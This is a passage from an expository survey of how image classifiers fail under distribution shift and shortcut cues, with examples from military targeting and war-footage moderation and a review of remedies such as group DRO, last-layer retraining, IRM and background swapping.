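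Armies may exercise less judgment even if it matters more. In a passage of Manson's book that Kraus quotes, one officer described approving Maven's conclusions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The think tank CSIS is more confident in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, noting that users can validate the AI's labels and arguing that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Measuring how often reviewers catch planted errors at full operational speed would help settle the disagreement.

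### Opponents who respond to the classifier

Snow falls regardless of what a classifier has learned. Write $Q$ for the distribution of images and labels in use. Under an ordinary shift, the expected penalty for a classifier $f$ is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(y,f(x))\big]$$

and $Q$ is the same whichever classifier the engineers choose. An opponent who wants the classifier to fail changes what it sees, so $Q$ becomes $Q_f$, a distribution that depends on $f$. Replacing the classifier then changes the data as well.

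In the cow and camel example, the classifier that relied on the ground did far worse on reversed backgrounds than on random ones. Such a reversal is unlikely to occur naturally, but an opponent who knew the classifier relied on the ground would want to cause one. Engineers could make the classifier rely on the animal's outline instead, but the opponent would then have a reason to alter outlines.

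A test on images collected before deployment measures a classifier's performance against an opponent who has not yet reacted to it. Average accuracy is also less informative in war, because the opponent has a strong reason to create more of the cases in which the classifier does worst. Retraining helps until the opponent adapts again. Lindsay argues similarly that a drone swarm might defeat a company of today's soldiers, but that the soldiers would change how they fight.

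Disguising a vehicle takes time and money, and some features are hard to change without making the vehicle useless. An opponent may also not know which cues the classifier uses or whether a disguise has worked. The classifier may therefore perform better in practice than in the worst case.

Deception can also change the right label for an image. Breaking Defense reported that Ukrainian decoys, such as fake rocket launchers, routinely trick Russian drone operators into wasting ammunition, and that machine vision has proved even easier to deceive. If an army fields one perfect fake for every real launcher, a picture that once almost certainly showed a real launcher now shows one only half the time. Neither a classifier nor a person can tell which it is from the picture alone, so a human check would need information from elsewhere.

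### War footage on social media

Moderators of war footage also have to label identical videos differently depending on who posts them. A video of an execution may be propaganda when the killers post it, evidence when a human rights group does, and news when a broadcaster does. A classifier that receives only the video can therefore face concept shift, meaning that the right label for the same pixels changes when different people post them. Adding the account name and caption as inputs would resolve some of these cases.

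In the summer of 2017, YouTube expanded its use of machine learning to find extremist videos. That August, the New York Times reported that, according to human rights groups, YouTube had inadvertently removed thousands of videos that could document atrocities in Syria. YouTube replied that with so many videos it sometimes made the wrong call, and that it reinstated videos and channels when it learned of a mistake. The same month, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied partly on execution videos from social media.

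In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its own reports and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. Uploaders may have deleted some of these posts themselves, so the 11% is not an error rate for classifiers.

YouTube makes exceptions for documentary material and encourages uploaders to explain the context. This is sensible advice for a newsroom, but a witness who uploads a raw clip during an attack may not have time to add it, and a propagandist can write a caption that sounds documentary.

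After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed content. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions, found in December 2023 that this had made mistaken removals more likely. In one case, automated systems removed an Instagram video showing dead and injured people, including children, after a strike near al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and Meta automatically rejected the appeal because its classifier had rated the video as highly likely to break the rules. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

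The same month, Human Rights Watch reported that it had documented 1,050 cases in which Meta removed or suppressed posts about the conflict, all but one of them peaceful expressions of support for Palestinians. The organisation had asked users to send in examples, so the count is weak evidence of how often Meta made mistakes or how evenly they were distributed. Meta denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice, and argued that about 1,000 examples out of so many posts did not prove systemic censorship.

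The Board's other case that December concerned a video of a woman pleading with the gunmen taking her hostage on 7 October. Meta at first removed it under its rule against showing identifiable victims of terrorist attacks. Within weeks, the company decided to allow such footage when people shared it to condemn or raise awareness of the kidnappings, and it restored the video. A classifier trained on the October decisions would have learned to remove a video that Meta's rules allowed in November.

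## Trials of methods meant to reduce the failures

A trial of a remedy can also test an explanation of the failures. If engineers break the link between birds and backgrounds in the training pictures, change nothing else, and the errors on unusual backgrounds disappear, then the link was causing them. The inference is weaker when a remedy changes several things at once. A failed remedy is weak evidence either way, because it may not have removed the cue it targeted.

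Most of the trials use Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its 4,795 training pictures include 184 land birds on water and only 56 water birds on land. Unless noted otherwise, the networks in this section are versions of ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the percentages are worst-group accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average penalty with the penalty of whichever group has the highest one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the network $f_\theta$ with

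$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

where $g$ runs over the groups (four in Waterbirds) and $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. In the two-cue cow and camel example, this objective would favour the outline over the ground. The method needs a group label for every training picture, but not for the pictures it later classifies.

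By itself, the new objective raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to name the hair colour and blond men are rare. Both kinds of training fitted nearly every training picture, so even the worst group's penalty was close to zero, leaving the objective almost nothing to improve.

The remedy was to stop the network from fitting its training pictures so closely. Group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights and 86.0% with a short training run. The same weight penalty lowered ordinary training to 21.3%, so it helped only with group DRO. This suggests that the 56 water birds on land were enough to teach a pretrained network a good deal about birds, but that ordinary training had mostly memorised them. Nagarajan and colleagues give a consistent account, in which a network relies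 on the background for most pictures and fits the few exceptions with small weights on shape.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed much less of the network. They trained it in the ordinary way, then kept its features and replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new layer relied less on a cue that was usually right.

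If new weights are enough, the network must already have had features that describe the bird. A second experiment supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. It scored 38.4% on the ordinary test, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey pictures. The first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but on the ordinary test the background features outweighed the bird features in its predictions.

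But these networks had already been trained on many bird pictures from ImageNet, so they may have learned the features there rather than from Waterbirds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues returned to Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits paired with vehicles, using networks with no earlier training. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the pictures, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. It did much worse when the match was perfect. In most cases, then, simplicity bias had hidden the vehicle features without stopping the network from learning them.

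Retraining only the last layer does not always work. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, such as a tint and a border, each matching the label 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer gave 43.6% on balanced groups and 19.0% on pictures with the cues randomised, while retraining the whole network on randomised pictures gave 71.3%. The network had mostly not learned the animal features. The claim that networks learn the core cue but underweight it therefore seems right for many pretrained networks but can't be assumed for others.

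### Looking for cues that work everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, uses training pictures from several environments, such as different farms. If grass goes with cows 95% of the time on one farm and 70% on another, the best weight for grass differs between the two. IRM looks for features $\Phi$ for which a single last layer $\beta$ is the best choice in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_{b}R_e(\Phi,b)\;\text{ for every } e$$

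$R_e$ is the average penalty in environment $e$, and $E$ is the number of environments. Engineers have to know which environment each picture came from, but not that grass is the problem.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that this often fails. In their model the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each environment has $d$ context features that follow a bell curve with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Suppose a network combines these features into one number, using a list of weights $p$. The best log-odds weight for that number is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/(\sigma_e^2\lVert p\rVert^2)$. It is the same in every environment if, for some constant $c$,

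$$p\cdot\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every } e$$

This gives $E$ equations in $d$ unknowns. When there are no more environments than context features, the equations generally have a solution, so some mixture of grass, shadow and fence posts passes IRM's test. A classifier that uses only context can then have a lower training penalty than one that uses only the animal. With more environments than context features, IRM finds the right classifier, provided everything is linear. But photographs have so many context features that few collections come from enough places to meet this condition.

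Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the result is worse for non-linear networks, which can nearly satisfy IRM's objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier in the training environments, yet have close to 0% accuracy when the context cues reverse. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable cue even in very simple problems and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training.

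### Swapping the backgrounds

Engineers can also remove the correlation from the pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a method called AutoBackSwap. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds, a second program fills the hole that each object leaves, and the classifier then trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. For Waterbirds, the small network learned from 287 pictures on which someone had marked roughly which patches contained the bird.

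The method's main advantage is that it works without a single mismatched picture:

| Training method | With the 240 mismatched pictures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining failed because there was no balanced set on which to fit the new layer. This is consistent with the experiment with grey backgrounds. The bird features may well have been present, but nothing in the data favored using them over the background.

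The rise in accuracy from 33.4% to 92.2% is strong evidence that the backgrounds caused most of the errors. AutoBackSwap also resized, moved and rotated the birds, so the test did not completely isolate the effect of the backgrounds. But variety alone does not explain the gain, because a set of standard alterations, such as blending pictures together and changing their colours, lowered accuracy under ordinary training from 33.4% to 15.9%. The quality of the filled-in scenery hardly mattered. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points compared with using a purpose-built program. Masks that cut off parts of the bird lowered accuracy far more.

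Background swapping works only for cues that can be separated from the object in the image. The dye on a tissue slide colours the tumour as well as its surroundings, so a tumour pasted into another slide would keep the colour of its original dye.

### Penalising the use of context

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, left the pictures alone and changed the penalty. The last layer of a convolutional network works on a grid of patches, so one can calculate how much each patch $j$ adds to the right category's lead over another category $k$. Call this amount $c_{jk}$. For one picture, the ordinary cross-entropy is

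$$\log\sum_k\exp\Big(-\sum_j c_{jk}\Big)$$

The new penalty treats patches outside the object differently:

$$\log\sum_k\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\in\text{object}}c_{jk}+\sum_{j\in\text{context}}|c_{jk}|\Big)$$

A helpful background lowers the loss under the ordinary penalty, but under the new one any contribution from the background raises it, even a helpful one. Training requires a rough mask of the object in each picture, which an existing segmentation program can supply, but the trained classifier doesn't need masks for new pictures.

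The test used the version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training pictures. An ordinary network got 98.7% on familiar combinations and 41.7% on reversed ones, which is worse than guessing. With the new penalty and a finer grid of patches, the scores were 94.4% and 79.1%. On that grid, the share of the evidence that came from context patches fell from 59% to 10%. The scores on reversed combinations are accuracies across all the reversed pictures, so they can't be compared directly with AutoBackSwap's 92.2%.

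A gap of 15 points remained, even though the context patches now contributed little. One likely reason is that each patch in a late layer also contains information from the area around it, so a patch on the bird can still reflect the water behind it. The gain was much smaller on a harder task, classifying ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.8%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by about a point. Setpal and Liu note that the method does not extend naturally to vision transformers, whose layers mix information from across the picture.

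### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classified pictures with diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Their program adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it given each possible label in turn. It repeats this with several samples of noise and picks the label with the smallest average error.

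As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, an ordinary network learns little more from a picture once it can predict the label from the background. A generator also has to model the bird's pixels, so it has to keep learning. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of online comments, using text generators in place of diffusion models. The training signal from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but did not fade for the generative one.

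They compared five benchmarks, with no group labels and no pretraining for any method. The middle column gives the best result, for each benchmark, among ordinary training and three methods designed to resist shortcuts:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best non-generative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
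| Tissue slides, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though only by a tiny margin on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is less dramatic than it looks, because a pretrained network gets about 75% with ordinary training and over 90% with a new last layer. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, the generative classifiers were also more accurate on familiar data, by about as much as their improvement under shift would predict. This looks more like better learning in general than a special resistance to shortcuts. The evidence for special resistance comes from CelebA and the online comments, and perhaps from the tissue slides, where the results were noisy. On the comments, however, ordinary accuracy fell from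 90.6% to 79.8%.

Generative classifiers also have no general advantage in theory. In a simple model with one core cue and one shortcut, the generative method did not rely on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples when the core cue was consistent. When Li and colleagues made the core cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one everywhere. The method relies most on the features that vary least within a category, and in a fixed camera's pictures those could well be the background. It is also slow because each picture needs many passes through a large network, and Li and colleagues call this amount of computation impractical at present.

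### Judging the object and the scene separately

All of the methods that suppress the background lose whatever honest information it carries. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, try to keep it. A detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and gives each one an objectness score $w_k$. The classifier labels every box, with confidence $p_k$, and separately labels the full picture, with confidence $p_F$. The program takes the box $\hat k$ with the highest $w_kp_k$, and uses its label if

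$$w_{\hat k}\,p_{\hat k}>w_1\,p_F$$

where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score. Otherwise it uses the label for the full picture. The method needs no group labels and works with existing classifiers, although retraining on cropped objects often helps.

With ConvNeXt, a small modern network, using only the crop raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.7% to 39.3% but lowered it from 81.3% to 76.4% on a set of ImageNet categories that depend heavily on their surroundings. Combining the labels from the crop and the full picture gave 37.9% on ObjectNet and 81.3% on the ImageNet set. In a test of naming fungi, which grow in characteristic places, accuracy was 47.6% with the full picture, 45.0% with the crop and 48.2% with both.

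Much of the gain on ObjectNet probably came from making the object larger, which weakens the result as evidence about context. Cropping every picture to its centre gave 37.5%, almost as much as using the detector. Finding the object mattered more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, where the centre crop gave 13.8% and the detector's crop 30.0%.

The combination also depends on confidence scores, which can be high even when the background misleads. Spawrious is a set of computer-generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and testing. On this set, a network trained on crops scored 96.4%, and combining it with the full picture lowered the score to 91.9%.

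### Reruns and careful baselines

New methods tend to look best in the papers that introduce them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing methods on equal terms. It has seven datasets, each with images from several domains, and nine baseline methods. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best results across all seven datasets.

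This conflicts less with the Waterbirds results than it first appears to, because the best methods on Waterbirds learn from labels that identify which pictures are mismatched. Methods for new domains usually get only the source of each picture, which is much weaker information. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained versions. Tuning a method on group-labelled pictures gives it information that would often be missing in use.

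More recent reruns agree about some methods and not others:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Kirichenko and colleagues | Roder and Schweighofer | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 90.7% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining has continued to perform well. Group DRO's results vary by nine points, and a plausible reason is how each trial chose the final network. Roder and Schweighofer chose it by average accuracy. Alavi used the network from the end of training, although Sagawa and colleagues had found that stopping early could make a large difference.

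In results on Spawrious compiled by Janouskova and colleagues, ordinary training reached 77.5% accuracy, IRM 75.5% and CORAL 89.7%. CORAL makes the statistics of the features similar across sources. But when Roder and Schweighofer reran CORAL and ordinary training on six versions of Spawrious, CORAL had higher worst-group accuracy on four and lower on two, and its largest lead was 8.5 points.

The Waterbirds benchmark has also needed correction. On a corrected version, ordinary networks reached 80.8% in an earlier study and 88.5% in Janouskova and colleagues' test. Differences in training may partly explain these scores, but errors in the original pictures probably made the problem look larger than it was. On the corrected version, cropping to the bird added only 3.6 points.

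### When one repair exposes another cue

Waterbirds has only one planted cue, though real photographs have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label 95% of the time, and neither matches in only 0.25% of pictures. Li and colleagues found that methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other.

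Alavi worked out why this happens in a simple linear model where cues add up as log-odds. The cow and camel example can show the mechanism if we add a third cue, a photographer's watermark that matches the label 90% of the time. The watermark then has a weight of 2.20, compared with 2.94 for the ground and 1.73 for the outline. The table shows the total log-odds for the right animal when its outline is clear. A positive total means a correct label, and "repaired" means that training randomised the cue, so its weight is zero.

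| Photograph | No repair | Watermark repaired | Ground repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground misleads | 0.99 | −1.21 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Watermark misleads | 2.48 | 4.68 | −0.46 | 1.73 |
| Both mislead | −3.41 | −1.21 | −0.46 | 1.73 |

Before any repair, the network labels a cow on sand correctly because the watermark and the outline together outweigh the ground. Repairing the watermark removes its contribution, and the network then labels the cow a camel. The ground's weight is still 2.94, but there is less evidence for "cow" to offset it. The bottom row improves with every repair, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as repairs cover more cues.

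A version of Waterbirds with added watermarks showed the same pattern. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% to 85.8% with randomised watermarks, 93.4% with randomised backgrounds and 98.2% with both.

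Cues can also compete when no method is used to reduce reliance on them. In *MiMu (2025)*, a network trained on pictures with both a background cue and a watermark often performed better than one trained with only the background cue, but worse than one trained with only the watermark. The watermark, the weaker shortcut, seems to have somewhat reduced the network's reliance on the background.

Given these results, a repaired cue may still have been a shortcut even if accuracy on some group falls after the repair. A test that removes one cue at a time can also miss a cue. When Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog pictures, randomising a single one rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it. A search for changed labels found no cues in three of five runs, while a search for changes in the scores found all eight.

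### Who names the harmful cue?

Group DRO needs a label for every group, last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, and both background methods assume that the background causes the harm. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* criticizes existing methods for assuming that engineers know the possible shortcuts beforehand or can find them with heatmaps of what influenced a label. Engineers often don't know the shortcuts beforehand. More than a decade after ImageNet appeared, Li and colleagues discovered that many of its photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and in many of the added errors the model labelled ordinary objects "carton".

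Just Train Twice uses a classifier's mistakes to identify the groups. It trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the pictures that the first got wrong. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds in results reported by Kirichenko and colleagues and 80.6% in Alavi's rerun, but engineers had used group-labelled pictures to choose its settings. Without those pictures, and without pretraining, it scored 32.9% in tests by Li, Kumar and Pathak, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. On UrbanCars, it closed the background gap but widened the gap for the second object to 16.4 points.

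ShortcutProbe, a newer method that uses category labels but no group labels, did much better in Alavi's comparison. It raised the score on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5% and on CelebA from 44.8% to 82.4%, but gave no improvement on two hard versions of Spawrious.

Alavi's own method uses a vision-language model to describe the pictures that a classifier gets wrong and those it gets right with high confidence. A language model turns the differences into guesses about context, such as "the background", and the method tests each guess by editing pictures. It identified the planted cues in Waterbirds and UrbanCars without a list of candidates. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, retraining reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than last-layer retraining with group labels.

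With edits from an image generator, the figures fell to 80.0% and 72.0%, and the method failed on CelebA. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed its checks had changed the type of background, so in these tests finding the cue was easier than removing it. Edits can also reduce accuracy by changing the object. When training randomised only the background and 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, accuracy on the watermarked birds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

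The same training pictures can fit more than one task, so even the automatic methods need outside assumptions. Alavi's method relies on a language model to separate differences in the object from differences in the context, which is probably easier for birds than for tissue slides.

None of these trials used violent video. If a classifier treats a first-person viewpoint as a sign of a game, swapping backgrounds would not help much, because the viewpoint affects the whole frame. Group DRO and last-layer retraining could define the groups by viewpoint and violence, but they would need footage of real first-person attacks, which Facebook had very little of.
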